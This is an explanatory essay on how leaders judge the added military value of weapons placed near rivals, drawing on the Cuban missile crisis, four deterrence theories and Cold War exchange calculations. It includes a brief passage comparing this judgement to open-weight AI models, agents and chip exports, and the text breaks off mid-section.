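# How Leaders Judge the Military Value of Weapons and AI Placed Close to Rivals

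## The question leaders ask and the background it needs

Marginal military value is how much a weapon changes a stated military outcome, compared with the same forces without it. Leaders have to judge it when a rival places a nuclear weapon near their territory, because the rival can often already do terrible harm from home. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 left an unusually full record of leaders making this judgement, and governments now face a similar judgement about advanced artificial intelligence.

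On 16 October 1962, the day President John F. Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was building missile sites in Cuba, his special counsel Theodore Sorensen drew up two pages of questions for the government to settle before it attacked anything. At the top of the list, in *Paper prepared by Sorensen, October 16*, he asked how many other Soviet missiles already pointed at the United States. If the answer was none, did a single complex pose a real threat, given how many weapons the United States had to deter its use? If the answer was many, how much would one more complex add to the megatonnage "hanging over our heads"? (A megaton is the explosive force of a million tons of TNT.)

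Both cases suggest that the Cuban missiles have little military value. If the Soviets had no other missiles, the threat of American retaliation would make the Cuban ones close to unusable. If they had many, the Cuban ones would add little to the total. Yet the rest of Sorensen's two-page list is mostly about how to get rid of them, by pressure on Moscow and Havana, sabotage or an air strike. It ends with the possibility that the Soviets might respond by hitting bases in Turkey or West Berlin.

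### The crisis in ten lines

Most of these dates come from the State Department's *The Cuban Missile Crisis, October 1962*. Those for the warhead shipment, Kennedy's briefing and the highest alert come from *The Cuban Missile Crisis* (Norris, 2012), a historian's count of the nuclear weapons each side had ready.

- July 1962: Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev and Cuban leader Fidel Castro secretly agree to put Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, to deter another invasion attempt after the failed American-backed landing at the Bay of Pigs.
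- 4 September: Kennedy publicly warns against bringing offensive weapons to the island.
- 4 October: A Soviet cargo ship unloads 90 nuclear warheads at the port of Mariel. American intelligence misses them.
- 14 October: An American U-2 spy plane photographs missile sites under construction.
- 16 October: Kennedy sees the photographs and convenes the group of advisers that became the ExComm.
- 22 October: Kennedy reveals the missiles on television, orders a naval "quarantine" of Cuba and demands their removal.
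- 24 October: The quarantine takes effect. Strategic Air Command, which runs the American bombers and long-range missiles, goes to DEFCON 2, the alert level just short of war.
- 26–27 October: Khrushchev offers to withdraw the missiles if the United States promises not to invade Cuba, then also demands that it remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. Air defences shoot down a U-2 over Cuba.
- 28 October: Khrushchev announces that he will dismantle the missiles. The night before, Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, had privately told the Soviet ambassador that the Jupiters would go.
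- 20 November 1962 to April 1963: Kennedy ends the quarantine once Moscow agrees to take its bombers home too, and the Jupiters leave Turkey.

### Why the distance mattered

The Arms Control Association classifies ballistic missiles by range. Medium-range missiles (MRBMs) cover 1,000 to 3,000 kilometres, intermediate-range missiles (IRBMs) 3,000 to 5,500, and intercontinental missiles (ICBMs) anything beyond that. By Norris's count, the Soviet Union in 1962 had over 550 MRBMs and IRBMs on its own soil, most of them probably meant for targets in Europe, but only about 42 ICBMs.

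Forward deployment places a capability nearer to a rival than the owner's home territory, often on an ally's soil, so that an old weapon can reach new targets. A medium-range ballistic missile in Cuba, for example, can threaten Florida, which it cannot reach from Russia. The *Joint Evaluation of Soviet Missile Threat in Cuba*, written by three American intelligence bodies and later published by the State Department, gave the two types of missile Moscow chose for the island ranges of 1,020 and 2,200 nautical miles (roughly 1,900 and 4,100 kilometres). The three bodies concluded on 18 October that a mixed force of both could strike almost any target in the United States. Deploying these missiles in Cuba was also cheaper for Moscow than building more intercontinental ballistic missiles.

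### With and without

The judgement that Sorensen was asking for is a subtraction:

marginal military value = V(existing forces + new weapon) − V(existing forces)

V is the score on the outcome being measured. The term after the minus sign is the baseline, the situation without the deployment. "Existing forces" has to mean both sides' forces, because what a missile can do depends on the forces it faces.

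People can get every part of this seemingly simple question wrong, including how many new weapons to count. Sorensen wrote about one complex. Two days later, a joint evaluation by the three intelligence bodies counted sixteen MRBMs that Soviet crews could fire within 18 hours of a decision. The three bodies thought the number would probably reach 32 within a week, and they expected IRBMs in December. By 27 October Raymond Garthoff, an analyst at the State Department, was working with 24 MRBM launchers and another 12 or 16 for IRBMs. In *The Military Significance of the Soviet Missile Bases in Cuba*, he added that without an effective quarantine Moscow could multiply the launchers until they threatened the whole strategic balance. So a leader who asks only how much the next complex matters can correctly answer "not much" each time and still end up facing a force that matters a great deal.

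An error in the baseline also distorts the judgment. American intelligence credited the Soviet Union with about 75 operational ICBM launchers, while Norris, relying on a historian of the Soviet rocket forces, gives 42 missiles. The 24 MRBM launchers in Cuba add 32 per cent to the first figure and 57 per cent to the second. Overestimating what a rival already has makes its next move look smaller than it is, so high estimates are not always cautious.

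The largest differences, though, come from V. At least five outcomes mattered in 1962, and the Cuban missiles score very differently on each.

### Five outcomes

Sorensen's megatonnage stands for the damage the owner can inflict, but how much the Cuban deployment added depends on which weapons are counted. Norris estimates that around 300 Soviet weapons could reach the United States, nearly all of them bombs on aircraft, and that 36 one-megaton warheads were delivered for the MRBMs in Cuba. By that count, the deployment added about 12 per cent. But Norris also thinks American and Canadian air defences would probably have stopped every Soviet bomber. Without the bombers, the 36 warheads add to a force of 42 missiles, an increase of about 86 per cent. The general in charge of the missiles in Cuba later said that only six to eight were operational on 28 October. Counting only those lowers the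 increase to between 14 and 19 per cent.

In all of these figures, the three-hundredth bomb is worth as much as the first. Kennedy disagreed, at least about his own arsenal. In a December 1962 interview (American Presidency Project, *Television and Radio Interview*), he doubted that Skybolt, a planned missile for the B-52 bomber, was worth another $2.5 billion when the country already had Polaris missiles in submarines and Minuteman missiles in the ground. "How many times do you have to hit a target with nuclear weapons?" he asked. If damage is the outcome and both sides can already inflict more than any government could accept, V levels off and almost any addition is worth close to nothing.

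It flattens more slowly if V measures the retaliation the rival could still deliver. A first strike is an attack meant to destroy the other side's nuclear forces before they can be used. It depends on counterforce, which means aiming at the rival's weapons and command systems rather than its cities. The attacker's purpose is damage limitation, which means reducing the retaliation it would suffer. The victim's retaliatory capacity, also called second-strike capability, is whatever it could still use after a surprise attack.

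Garthoff estimated that at the end of 1962, with the Cuban bases complete, a Soviet attack without warning would leave the United States with about 15 per cent of its weapons, about 30 per cent fewer than would have survived without the bases. This implies that roughly 21 per cent would have survived without them. The bases would therefore have reduced the surviving weapons by about six percentage points of the original force, or nearly a third of what the United States would have had left to retaliate with. Both descriptions are accurate, but they give quite different impressions of the danger.

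Garthoff called the change a serious dilution of the American deterrent, but he thought it very unlikely to tempt Moscow into war, because the surviving American forces could still do considerable destruction and the Soviets could not count on so complete a surprise. Kennedy was blunter, telling his interviewers that once Khrushchev fired, it was "all over anyway", since enough would be left to destroy the Soviet Union. Some of the surviving weapons would be at sea. Norris counts three Polaris submarines on alert in ordinary times, with a total of 48 missiles, and missiles in Cuba were no use against submarines that Moscow could not locate.

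Placing missiles in Cuba also shortened warning time, the interval between detecting an attack and its arrival. Norris estimates that an MRBM would have taken about 13 minutes to reach Washington from Cuba, while an ICBM from the Soviet Union needed about half an hour. In addition, the big American early-warning radars covered the Arctic approach and, according to the joint evaluation, gave no warning of anything launched from Cuba. A radar facing south could have restored some of the lost warning time, so part of the missiles' advantage came from a gap in radar coverage that the United States could close.

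Bombers need warning time to get off the ground, and Kennedy pointed out that a president can recall them after a false alarm but cannot recall missiles. He could imagine having to decide within 15 minutes on incomplete information, but he did not expect to fire on that basis because Polaris alone "permits us to wait". By his reasoning, the value of warning time depends on the retaliatory capacity behind it. A government whose forces will survive an attack can do without minutes that would be vital to one whose forces are all on runways.

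Kennedy explained why the missiles had mattered in terms of bargaining position, meaning what a state can get from others because of the forces they believe it has. He said in the same interview that the Soviets did not intend to fire from Cuba, because they had missiles at home for that. But unveiling the missiles so close to the United States, as he believed Khrushchev planned to do in November, would have "politically changed the balance of power", or would have appeared to, and "appearances contribute to reality". He was speaking on television two months after a decision that had risked nuclear war, so his explanation is partly a justification, but it matches what some officials were writing at the time. *Memorandum for Discussion During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1962), reproduced by Teaching American History and apparently written by CIA director John McCone, lists three Soviet purposes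 on 17 October. Only one is a stronger strike against the United States. The others are to give Cuba a means of hitting back if attacked and to impress the rest of Latin America.

American officials reasoned the same way about their own missiles. In *Memorandum from Kitchen to Nitze, October 27*, Kitchen conceded that the Jupiters in Turkey were "not important as a military-strategic asset" but still gave them "elemental significance" as symbols of the alliance. Garthoff could count bomber bases within range, but nobody can calculate a change in bargaining position, because it exists only so far as other governments believe in it. An analyst who wants a deployment to look important can always find such a change.

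The remaining consideration is the risk of unauthorised use. A deployment can make its owner worse off if it raises the chance that someone fires without orders. That risk depends heavily on custody, the physical possession of a weapon as distinct from the authority to order its use. The Defense Department's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978) treats custody and location as separate subjects. With the Jupiters, for example, the Turkish air force took over the missile squadron near Izmir on 22 October 1962, in the middle of the crisis, while Strategic Air Command kept the warheads.

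In Cuba, Soviet crews manned the long-range missiles, and the joint evaluation assumed that any order to fire would come from the Soviet Union. It did not cover the shorter-range nuclear weapons, because Washington did not know they were there. Kristensen and Norris estimate in *Cuban Missile Crisis* that 158 warheads were on the island or in its ports by the start of the quarantine. Nearly 100 of them were for short-range rockets and cruise missiles that Soviet troops would most likely have used against an American landing. Historians disagree about whether the local commander ever had permission to use them on his own judgement. Norris quotes one who thinks Moscow had forbidden it but had no technical means of preventing it. American estimates of what the deployment added left out these weapons, whose use was probably the most likely way for a nuclear war to begin.

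### The counterparts in AI

Advanced AI has no launch sites, but several things that states and companies do with it raise the same question. The closest match is a system that could threaten retaliatory forces, for instance by helping to find submarines or breaking into command networks, because V can then be the surviving retaliation that Garthoff estimated. AI chips sold abroad are a little like the Jupiter missiles, since both are hardware on foreign soil in the hands of foreign operators, but the chip seller has no warhead to keep back. The maker of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, gives up custody of every copy and cannot recall any of them. Agents are AI systems that carry out long series of actions with little supervision, and once an operator connects them to live networks, they can reach a rival at any geographical distance. Developers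 already do a similar subtraction when they estimate a model's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds compared with a stated baseline such as existing tools or rival models.

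## What deterrence theory says an extra weapon can add

Deterrence means discouraging an attack by threatening a response that would hurt the attacker more than the attack could help it. Strategists have argued since the 1940s about how much an extra weapon adds to that threat. Most of their answers fall under four theories, here called saturation, damage limitation, risk-taking and commitment. All four are about arsenals or alliances in general, so their implications for a single weapon near a rival's border depend on their premises.

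### Saturation

According to the saturation argument, no government would accept the destruction of its own society for any gain, and a fairly small nuclear force can destroy a society even after absorbing a surprise attack. A state with such a force therefore already deters whatever nuclear weapons can deter, and additional weapons add almost nothing.

The American strategist Bernard Brodie helped lay the groundwork for deterrence theory at the start of the nuclear age. In a passage quoted in American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*, he and his co-authors argued that neither Americans nor Russians could feel safe unless an atomic attack by either side was certain to bring a devastating atomic attack in return. The political scientists Kenneth Waltz and Robert Jervis later applied this argument to the size of arsenals. Waltz held that a state that can already do unacceptable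 damage gains nothing from being able to do more. A country can win a nuclear exchange by every military measure and still lose its cities, so Jervis thought that people who compare arsenals are still thinking about conventional war, in which an army protects its own country by beating the other army.

Under defense secretary Robert McNamara, the Pentagon judged how large a nuclear force it needed by a standard of "assured destruction", meaning the ability to kill 20 to 25 per cent of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry after a Soviet attack. Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, who worked in its Systems Analysis Office at the time, describe this standard in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971), which the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* summarises. The Systems Analysis Office estimated that 100 one-megaton warheads would kill 37 million people, or 15 per cent of the population,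 and destroy 59 per cent of industry. A second hundred would raise those shares to 21 and 72 per cent, adding only 6 and 13 percentage points.

McNamara had used a longer table in about 1964, with somewhat lower estimates. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, reprinted it in *The U.S. Nuclear War Plan*. The estimates below assume that Soviet cities had little protection against fallout. The columns on what each doubling adds show the difference between each row and the one before it.

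| One-megaton warheads delivered | Soviet people killed | Added by the doubling | Deaths per extra warhead | Soviet industry destroyed | Added by the doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 million (11%) | – | 250,000 | 50% | – |
| 200 | 46 million (19%) | 8 points | 210,000 | 65% | 15 points |
| 400 | 68 million (28%) | 9 points | 110,000 | 74% | 9 points |
| 800 | 94 million (39%) | 11 points | 65,000 | 77% | 3 points |
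| 1,600 | 118 million (49%) | 10 points | 30,000 | 80% | 3 points |

Industrial damage follows the theory closely, with almost no increase after 400 warheads. Deaths keep rising throughout the table. Each doubling of the number of warheads kills roughly another tenth of the population, although it takes twice as many extra warheads as the previous doubling. McNamara's explanation was that the attacker runs out of large cities. Beyond about 850 warheads, it would be aiming at towns of fewer than 20,000 people.

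Each extra warhead aimed at the same target also adds less than the one before. If each has an independent probability p of destroying the target, n of them destroy it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n, and the nth warhead adds p(1 − p)^(n−1) to that probability. With p at 0.8, the first warhead adds 80 percentage points, the second 16 and the third about 3.

The table shows diminishing returns, but deciding where to stop requires a judgment that Soviet leaders would not act differently if they expected 94 million deaths instead of 68 million, an enormous difference. Enthoven and Smith acknowledged this, calling the criterion a "judgment" that the defense secretary had reached and others had accepted. The criterion was also useful in budget fights. William Kaufmann, who had advised McNamara, recalled in 1996 that it was mainly "a device to try to fend off the Air Force", according to Air & Space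 Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD*. The overall pattern of diminishing returns deserves more trust than any single row, because the estimates varied. In his 1967 *Mutual Deterrence* speech, McNamara said 400 weapons would kill over a third of the Soviet population and destroy half its industry, while his earlier table gave 28 and 74 per cent.

Critics of saturation focus on that judgement. Payne (2016), a long-standing opponent of small deterrent forces, points out that people starting from the same premises have arrived at anything from several weapons to several hundred, including one Air Force estimate of exactly 311. A paper published by Brookings (2012) calls the method "comforting and convenient" because it makes a hard question about an opponent's mind look like arithmetic. According to *The U.S. Nuclear War Plan*, Pentagon spokesmen in the later Cold War doubted that Soviet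 leaders valued their own population enough to be deterred by threats against cities. They wanted to threaten Soviet nuclear forces and command bunkers instead.

McNamara did not limit the force to 400 megatons. He told his 1967 audience that the forces on alert alone carried more than 2,200 weapons. His staff wanted bombers, land-based missiles and submarines each to be able to deliver 400 megatons, in case the others failed. If all three succeeded, the combined 1,200 megatons would kill another 17 per cent of the Soviet population but destroy only another 5 per cent of industry. Saturation theorists can accept this as insurance, since an extra weapon is still worth having if it makes retaliation more certain. The table counts only warheads that arrive, and the Department of Defense's *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War* records McNamara's view that planners should size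 the force for the worst plausible start to a war.

Moving a missile closer to a rival's cities adds nothing if the owner has a secure retaliatory force that can already destroy them from home. But if the owner is not sure that its weapons would get through, a forward missile could make retaliation certain. The Soviet Union was arguably in that position in 1962, when it had few intercontinental missiles and its bombers were vulnerable. Even then, the new missiles would have to survive long enough for their crews to fire them, which is hard for launchers in the open within easy reach of the rival's aircraft.

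### Damage limitation

Supporters of damage limitation consider what happens if deterrence fails. They assume that a state can destroy some of the weapons its rival would otherwise fire back, and that leaders care how bad a catastrophe is. If both are true, the number, accuracy and position of weapons still matter long after each side can destroy the other's cities.

Paul Nitze, the Pentagon official who received Kitchen's memorandum on the Jupiters in 1962, made a famous version of the argument in the 1970s. He feared that a Soviet first strike could destroy most American land-based missiles while Moscow held back enough weapons to deter any reply against its cities. An American president would then have to choose between giving in and starting an exchange of attacks on cities. Soviet leaders who foresaw that choice could press harder in a crisis without firing anything. More recently, the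 political scientist Matthew Kroenig has argued that the side that expects to suffer less in a nuclear war will run greater risks to get its way. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press have used attack modelling to argue that better sensors and accuracy have made retaliatory forces easier to destroy.

McNamara estimated how many Americans a Soviet attack would kill, assuming ten-megaton warheads and limited fallout protection. If 800 warheads arrived, they would kill 164 million people, or 78 per cent of the population. If 400 arrived, they would kill 143 million, so stopping half of the 800 would save 21 million lives, or about 53,000 per warhead stopped. Reducing the number that arrived from 200 to 100 would save 28 million, or 280,000 per warhead stopped. Because each extra warhead kills fewer people than the one before, a defender saves more lives with each further warhead it stops. This is why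 damage limitation looks most promising against a small arsenal. Counterforce was "essentially hopeless" when Russia had thousands of weapons, according to a Federation of American Scientists study of what nuclear weapons are for, but it may be less so against much smaller forces.

In deterrence theory, a forward weapon is valuable if it can destroy retaliatory forces that a weapon at home would miss. A missile with a short flight time might catch bombers or leaders by surprise, but not submarines at sea. A launcher near the rival is also an obvious target for the rival's first strike.

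Jervis replies that the achievable savings are too small to change anyone's decision. If the United States somehow stopped seven of every eight warheads in the example, the remaining 100 would still kill 88 million people, and no president would consider that a victory or start a war because of it. Kroenig would answer that 76 million more Americans would be alive than if all 800 had arrived, and that no president would ignore the difference. The disagreement is partly about timing. Once a war has begun, saving those 76 million people matters more than anything else. It is much less clear that the prospect of saving them would make a president bolder beforehand, as the argument about bargaining requires.

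Charles Glaser, a political scientist, argues that the benefits of trying to limit damage may not last, because a rival that sees its retaliatory capacity shrinking can build more weapons. The rival may also take the programme as evidence that an attack is coming, and in a crisis it would have a reason to fire before it lost its forces. There is some support for this in the Cold War record. The National Security Archive (2018), which publishes declassified government documents, describes how American planners found more Soviet nuclear installations and added them to the target list, which raised the Pentagon's requirements for weapons. In the archive's account, this gave the competition momentum and made it less stable. A government pursuing damage limitation needs more weapons as its rival's force grows, whereas under saturation it can say that it has enough.

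McNamara ran into this problem. He had wanted the United States to spare cities and aim at military targets, but in 1963 he abruptly switched to threatening certain destruction. According to *Assured Destruction*, a chapter in *The Evolution of Nuclear Strategy*, damage limitation was confusing the deterrence message. Even so, the National Security Archive notes that a pre-emptive attack remained an option in the American war plan and that the logic of damage limitation became "deeply ingrained" in decisions about the size of the arsenal.

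### Risk-taking

If an all-out nuclear war would destroy both sides, neither can plausibly threaten to start one deliberately over anything less than its own survival. Yet nuclear states do get concessions from each other, which saturation does not explain. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that they do this by competing in taking risks. A government that would never choose a nuclear war can still choose to make one more likely, because nobody fully controls the accidents, misunderstandings and local commanders in a crisis. He compared this to two climbers roped together near the edge of a cliff. Neither can convincingly threaten to jump, but either can frighten the other by moving closer to the edge, where the ground might give way.

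A simple calculation shows how this works. Suppose a government believes that its rival will back down unless disaster comes first. It values winning the dispute at S, counts the disaster as a loss of D, and gets zero if it gives in. With a probability r of disaster, it should hold out as long as

(1 − r) × S − r × D > 0, or r < S / (S + D)

If S is 1 and D is 99, the government will hold out until the risk reaches 1 per cent. A rival that cares four times as much about the dispute will hold out until the risk is about 4 per cent. (The numbers are invented, and no government could measure its risk this closely.)

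A forward weapon can raise r without changing D. It shortens the time to check a false alarm and puts more people in a position to fire. A nervous rival may also attack it before anyone can use it. An analyst who compared war outcomes with and without the weapon would find no difference and conclude that it was worthless, even though it had made the crisis much more dangerous.

But both sides face the extra risk, so the weapon does not necessarily help its owner. Suppose a deployment raises r from 0.5 to 2 per cent in the example above. The government with the 1 per cent limit will now give in, even if the missiles are its own. A state that moves weapons forward is betting that its rival will give in first, which is a bad bet when the rival cares more about the territory. Anyone who judges the deployment only by how frightened the rival is will miss this.

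Kroenig's argument fits into the same formula. If superior forces halve D, the first government's limit rises from 1 to about 2 per cent, and that government can hold out longer. If Jervis is right, a leader facing 80 million deaths feels much the same as one facing 160 million, so D and the limit hardly change. Their dispute over arsenals is therefore about how leaders think about very large losses, and more precise estimates of the damage would not settle it.

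The main weakness of Schelling's theory is that neither r nor a government's limit can be observed. If a state backs down, an analyst can always say afterwards that it had less resolve. To test the theory, the analyst has to judge each side's stakes and willingness to run risks before knowing which one backed down.

### Commitment

The last theory is about promises to allies. Most people expect a country to defend itself, but an ally has to wonder whether another country would go to war on its behalf. In *The Art of Commitment*, another chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling observed that nobody thought Churchill had recalculated whether Britain should fight before he promised to fight on the beaches. Britain's declaration of war over the attack on Poland, however, was a matter of policy. Because a rival can hope that a policy will change, a country has to make its threat to fight for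 an ally convincing.

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways a government can signal its interests credibly. It can tie its hands by arranging to suffer later if it backs down, for example by making a public promise that voters would punish it for breaking. Or it can sink costs by doing something expensive now, such as mobilising troops, which it has to pay for whatever happens afterwards. *International Institutions* (Martin 2010) points out that people often muddled the two before Fearon, and they still sound alike because both involve a loss to the government.

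A little algebra makes the difference clear. Let v be what the ally is worth to its protector, and c what it would cost to fight for it. The protector has already spent k on the deployment and would pay a penalty of a for abandoning the ally. If it fights, it ends up with v − c − k. If it backs down, it ends up with −a − k. It will therefore fight when

v − c − k > −a − k, or v + a > c

Money already spent on a deployment doesn't change whether the protector will fight, because it is gone either way, but a penalty for staying out can. Suppose the protector values the ally at 6 and would lose 10 in a war. With no deployment, it would stay out, because fighting would leave it 4 worse off. If staying out carried a penalty of 5, it would fight, because losing 4 is better than losing 5. If it had instead spent 5 on the deployment, it would still stay out, because it would lose 5 by staying out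 and 9 by fighting.

Tying hands can change what a government will do, whereas a sunk cost can only reveal what it was already willing to do. The sunk cost works as a signal only if a government that did not care about the ally would have refused to pay it. If a bluffing government could gain more than the cost, k, by seeming committed, it would pay too, and the rival would learn nothing. On the sunk-cost view, a cheap deployment is therefore weak evidence of resolve, even if it impresses people at first.

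In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, but they also run a greater risk of war. A government that has made retreat painful may fight when it would rather not. Sinking costs leaves the government free to change its mind, and the ally worries that it will.

Real deployments usually both sink costs and tie leaders' hands. A missile base costs money to build, and the government that built it would be embarrassed to leave under pressure. Troops tie hands even more firmly. Schelling's example was the Western garrison in Berlin. It could not have held the city, but if its soldiers had died there, the governments that sent them would have found it very hard to stop fighting. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* adds installment costs, which are spread over time like the upkeep of a base, and reducible costs, which a state can partly offset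 later.

A weapon may also improve the protector's chances in the war itself, which lowers c and makes fighting more attractive for ordinary military reasons. But even an obsolete missile can reassure an ally if removing it would look like desertion, as Kitchen thought removing the Jupiters would. An ally must also know about a weapon to be reassured by it, however effective the weapon is.

### Evidence that would separate the theories

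Almost all of the four theories' claims are compatible. Each extra warhead kills fewer additional people than the one before, destroying a rival's weapons saves lives, crises can get out of control, and allies watch what their protectors do. The theories conflict mainly because each measures the military value of an extra weapon by a different outcome.

| Theory | The outcome that counts | When a forward weapon adds most | Evidence that would favour the theory |
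|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Whether the rival must expect unacceptable retaliation | The owner's retaliation was not yet certain | Leaders with secure forces act the same way whether the rival adds ten missiles or a hundred |
| Damage limitation | How much harm the rival's retaliation would do | It can destroy forces that weapons at home would miss | Leaders ask how many weapons would survive, and become bolder or more cautious as the answer changes |
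| Risk-taking | How likely a crisis is to escape control | It puts more pressure on the rival than on its owner | Leaders give way when they fear losing control, even though the balance of forces has not changed |
| Commitment | Whether others believe that the owner will fight | It is visible, and either expensive to deploy or painful to withdraw | Allies value the weapon's presence more than its performance, and object when the owner removes it |

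The best-known facts often do not help to choose between the rows. A government that demands the removal of a rival's missile may fear a first strike, an accident or the loss of an ally's confidence. Its demand is evidence against the idea that the missile made no difference to anyone. But saturation is partly advice about how governments should act, and a government that overreacts to an unimportant missile, or keeps buying weapons after it has enough, has ignored the advice without proving it wrong.

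Secret deployments reveal more about the owner's purpose. For damage limitation, a hidden missile is at least as useful as a visible one, since it may catch the rival unprepared. But it cannot signal commitment until someone discovers it. It can also raise the risk of accidental war, but that risk cannot put pressure on a rival that does not know about it. An owner that plans to keep its missiles secret even after they are ready probably wants them for war, while one that plans to hide them only until it can reveal them probably also wants the political effect.

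Replacing a weapon can also help to distinguish the theories. Suppose that a protector replaces an old missile on an ally's soil with a submarine that can hit the same targets and is much harder to destroy. This improves the protector's capacity to retaliate, so someone who cares about assured retaliation should welcome the change. If the ally protests anyway, it was probably counting on the missile as a commitment. The reasons it gives in private are better evidence than its public statements, because allies and protectors can both gain from exaggerating a weapon's importance in public.

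## What force calculations show about weapons placed forward

Saturation and damage limitation both depend on how many weapons would survive an attack. Since the early 1950s, planners have estimated this with exchange calculations, which set one side's weapons against the other's and count what is left. These calculations, simple enough to do by hand, show that a missile near a rival can be very valuable if its owner strikes first but of little use if the owner waits.

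### How an exchange calculation works

Analysts need to know how many launchers the attacker has, what share of its weapons will work (their reliability), and the weapons' explosive yield and accuracy. They measure accuracy by circular error probable (CEP), the radius of the circle around the aim point in which half the warheads will land. They also need to know how many targets the defender has, how much blast each can withstand and how much warning its crews will get.

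These inputs first give p, the probability that one weapon destroys one target. If the warhead has to land within a distance R of the target to destroy it, then

p = reliability × (1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²))

Garthoff credited the Soviet missiles in Cuba with a reliability of 80 per cent and a CEP (the radius within which half the warheads are expected to land) of 1 to 1.5 nautical miles. If the CEP is 1.5 nautical miles and a warhead wrecks parked bombers within 3 nautical miles, one missile has a 75 per cent chance of destroying them. Against a missile in a concrete silo, the same warhead might have to land within 0.75 nautical miles, and the chance falls to about 13 per cent. Better aim helps more than a bigger warhead, because the destructive radius grows only with the cube root of the yield. An attacker has to multiply the yield by eight to gain as much as it would from halving the CEP.

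The second step gives the survivors. If the attacker fires k weapons at each of N targets,

expected survivors = N(1 − p)^k

In a hypothetical case, a defender has 20 air bases with ten bombers at each. The attacker has ten missiles at home that can reach the bases, with p = 0.75, and is considering placing more missiles near the defender.

| Missiles fired | Bases expected to survive | Destroyed by the last ten missiles |
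|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.5 | 7.5 |
| 20 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| 30 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| 40 | 1.3 | 1.9 |

The first ten forward missiles are worth as much as the ten at home, because they hit bases that nothing else could reach. The next ten can only hit bases a second time, so they are worth a quarter as much. A forward deployment therefore adds most when its owner does not yet have enough missiles to hit every target once.

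The number of bombers destroyed also depends on how much warning the crews get. If half the bombers on each base can take off before a missile arrives, the first ten forward missiles destroy 37 or 38 bombers instead of 75. If the crews have too little time to react, the missiles still destroy 75.

The formula assumes that each weapon succeeds or fails independently of the others. If every missile of one type has the same guidance fault, or the attacker has the wrong coordinates for a base, a second missile will probably miss for the same reason as the first. Calculations that ignore these shared errors make large attacks look more reliable than they are.

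### Bombers close to the Soviet Union

The best-known early study of forward bases dealt with American bombers. RAND, a research organisation working for the US Air Force, started the study in 1951 to answer questions from the Air Staff. The full report, known as R-266, is *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954).

The Air Force was planning for about 1,600 B-47 jet bombers, counting the reconnaissance version. A B-47 could fly 1,750 nautical miles to a target and return without refuelling, but the bases in the United States were 3,300 to more than 6,000 nautical miles from the Soviet industrial heartland. The Air Force therefore intended to keep most of the bombers at home in peacetime and move nearly all the combat-ready ones overseas once a war began. They would use about 70 overseas bases, half for operations and half for stopovers.

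Basing bombers close to their targets saved a lot of money on tanker aircraft. Wohlstetter and colleagues calculated that a B-47 force refuelled in the air cost three times as much at a radius of 3,600 nautical miles as it did unrefuelled at 1,750. At 4,200 miles it cost five times as much, and at 5,200 miles ten times. Basing bombers closer also saved time. Wohlstetter and Rowen (1952), in *Campaign Time Pattern, Sortie Rate, and Base Location*, considered the possibility that a force overseas could fly more than two and a half times as many strikes in a given period as the same force flying from home.

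But the bombers would also be close to the Soviet air force. An attack on the United States with 120 atomic bombs could destroy 75 to 85 per cent of the medium bombers there if they had too little warning, but less than 20 per cent with enough warning. Crews overseas could not count on getting away, because warning times were very short, Soviet aircraft could stage frequent false attacks, and five-sixths of the planned bases were within 100 miles of the sea, where radar coverage was poor. A single 40-kiloton bomb dropped with ordinary accuracy would destroy or seriously damage at least 80 per cent of the aircraft on a typical base. A small number of bombs could therefore destroy most of the bombers that had survived the attack on the United States.

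Better defences could fix some of this. Adding radar, fighters, shelters and dispersed parking raised the cost of buying each bomber by 30 per cent, but cut the cost of each bomber that survived to fight by 35 per cent. These defences worked only if the Soviet attack was fairly small, and the Soviets could respond to a doubling of American bases by doubling the number of bombs. Against 30 Soviet bombs, the improved overseas system was a respectable second choice. Against 120, it cost as much as flying from the United States with tankers, which in the study's main comparison cost more than three times as much as the best system.

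Moving the bombers part of the way back was the worst option. Intermediate bases still needed expensive tankers and were outside the American warning network, so an atomic attack would catch about as many bombers on the ground there as at the forward bases.

Wohlstetter and colleagues recommended keeping the bombers in the United States, with better warning and a practised plan for getting them into the air. On the way to their targets, the bombers would land at overseas bases to refuel, spending only two or three hours on the ground at those closest to the enemy. Building and supplying a refuelling base added about 15 per cent to the three-year cost of a bomber wing, whereas operating the wing from overseas added more than 50 per cent to its peacetime cost. It made sense to store fuel near the enemy because it was expensive to carry and cheap to lose, but the bombers were too expensive to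 risk basing there.

The study measured the cost of destroying Soviet targets in a war in which the Soviet Union was also attacking the bombers. A base that was a poor place to keep bombers could still reassure an ally. Replying to a critic of a later article, in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Another Look at the Importance of Overseas Bases*, Wohlstetter said that the article had dealt with "only one of the functions of overseas bases", their support for the strategic deterrent force, and that he regarded the bases themselves as indispensable.

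The recommendation also depended on having warning of an attack, which missiles would soon eliminate. Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954), in *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960*, tentatively concluded that every defence then planned or recommended for the bombers would be useless against an intercontinental missile that arrived with essentially no warning. RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950s and 1960s* (1956) proposed 50 measures to help bombers at home detect an attack, escape it and recover afterwards. Missiles in Cuba threatened to undo much of that work because they would come from a direction the big warning radars did not cover.

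### Thirty-six launchers in Cuba

The Soviet Union in 1962 was like the attacker with ten missiles and 20 targets. It had hundreds of medium-range missiles that could not reach the United States from Soviet territory, and too few intercontinental ones to cover the American bases. On 16 October, the CIA calculated which bases the Soviet Union could reach from Cuba. Missiles with a range of 700 nautical miles could reach seven bomber and tanker bases. Those with a range of 1,100 could reach 18 such bases, along with an ICBM base and three major naval bases.

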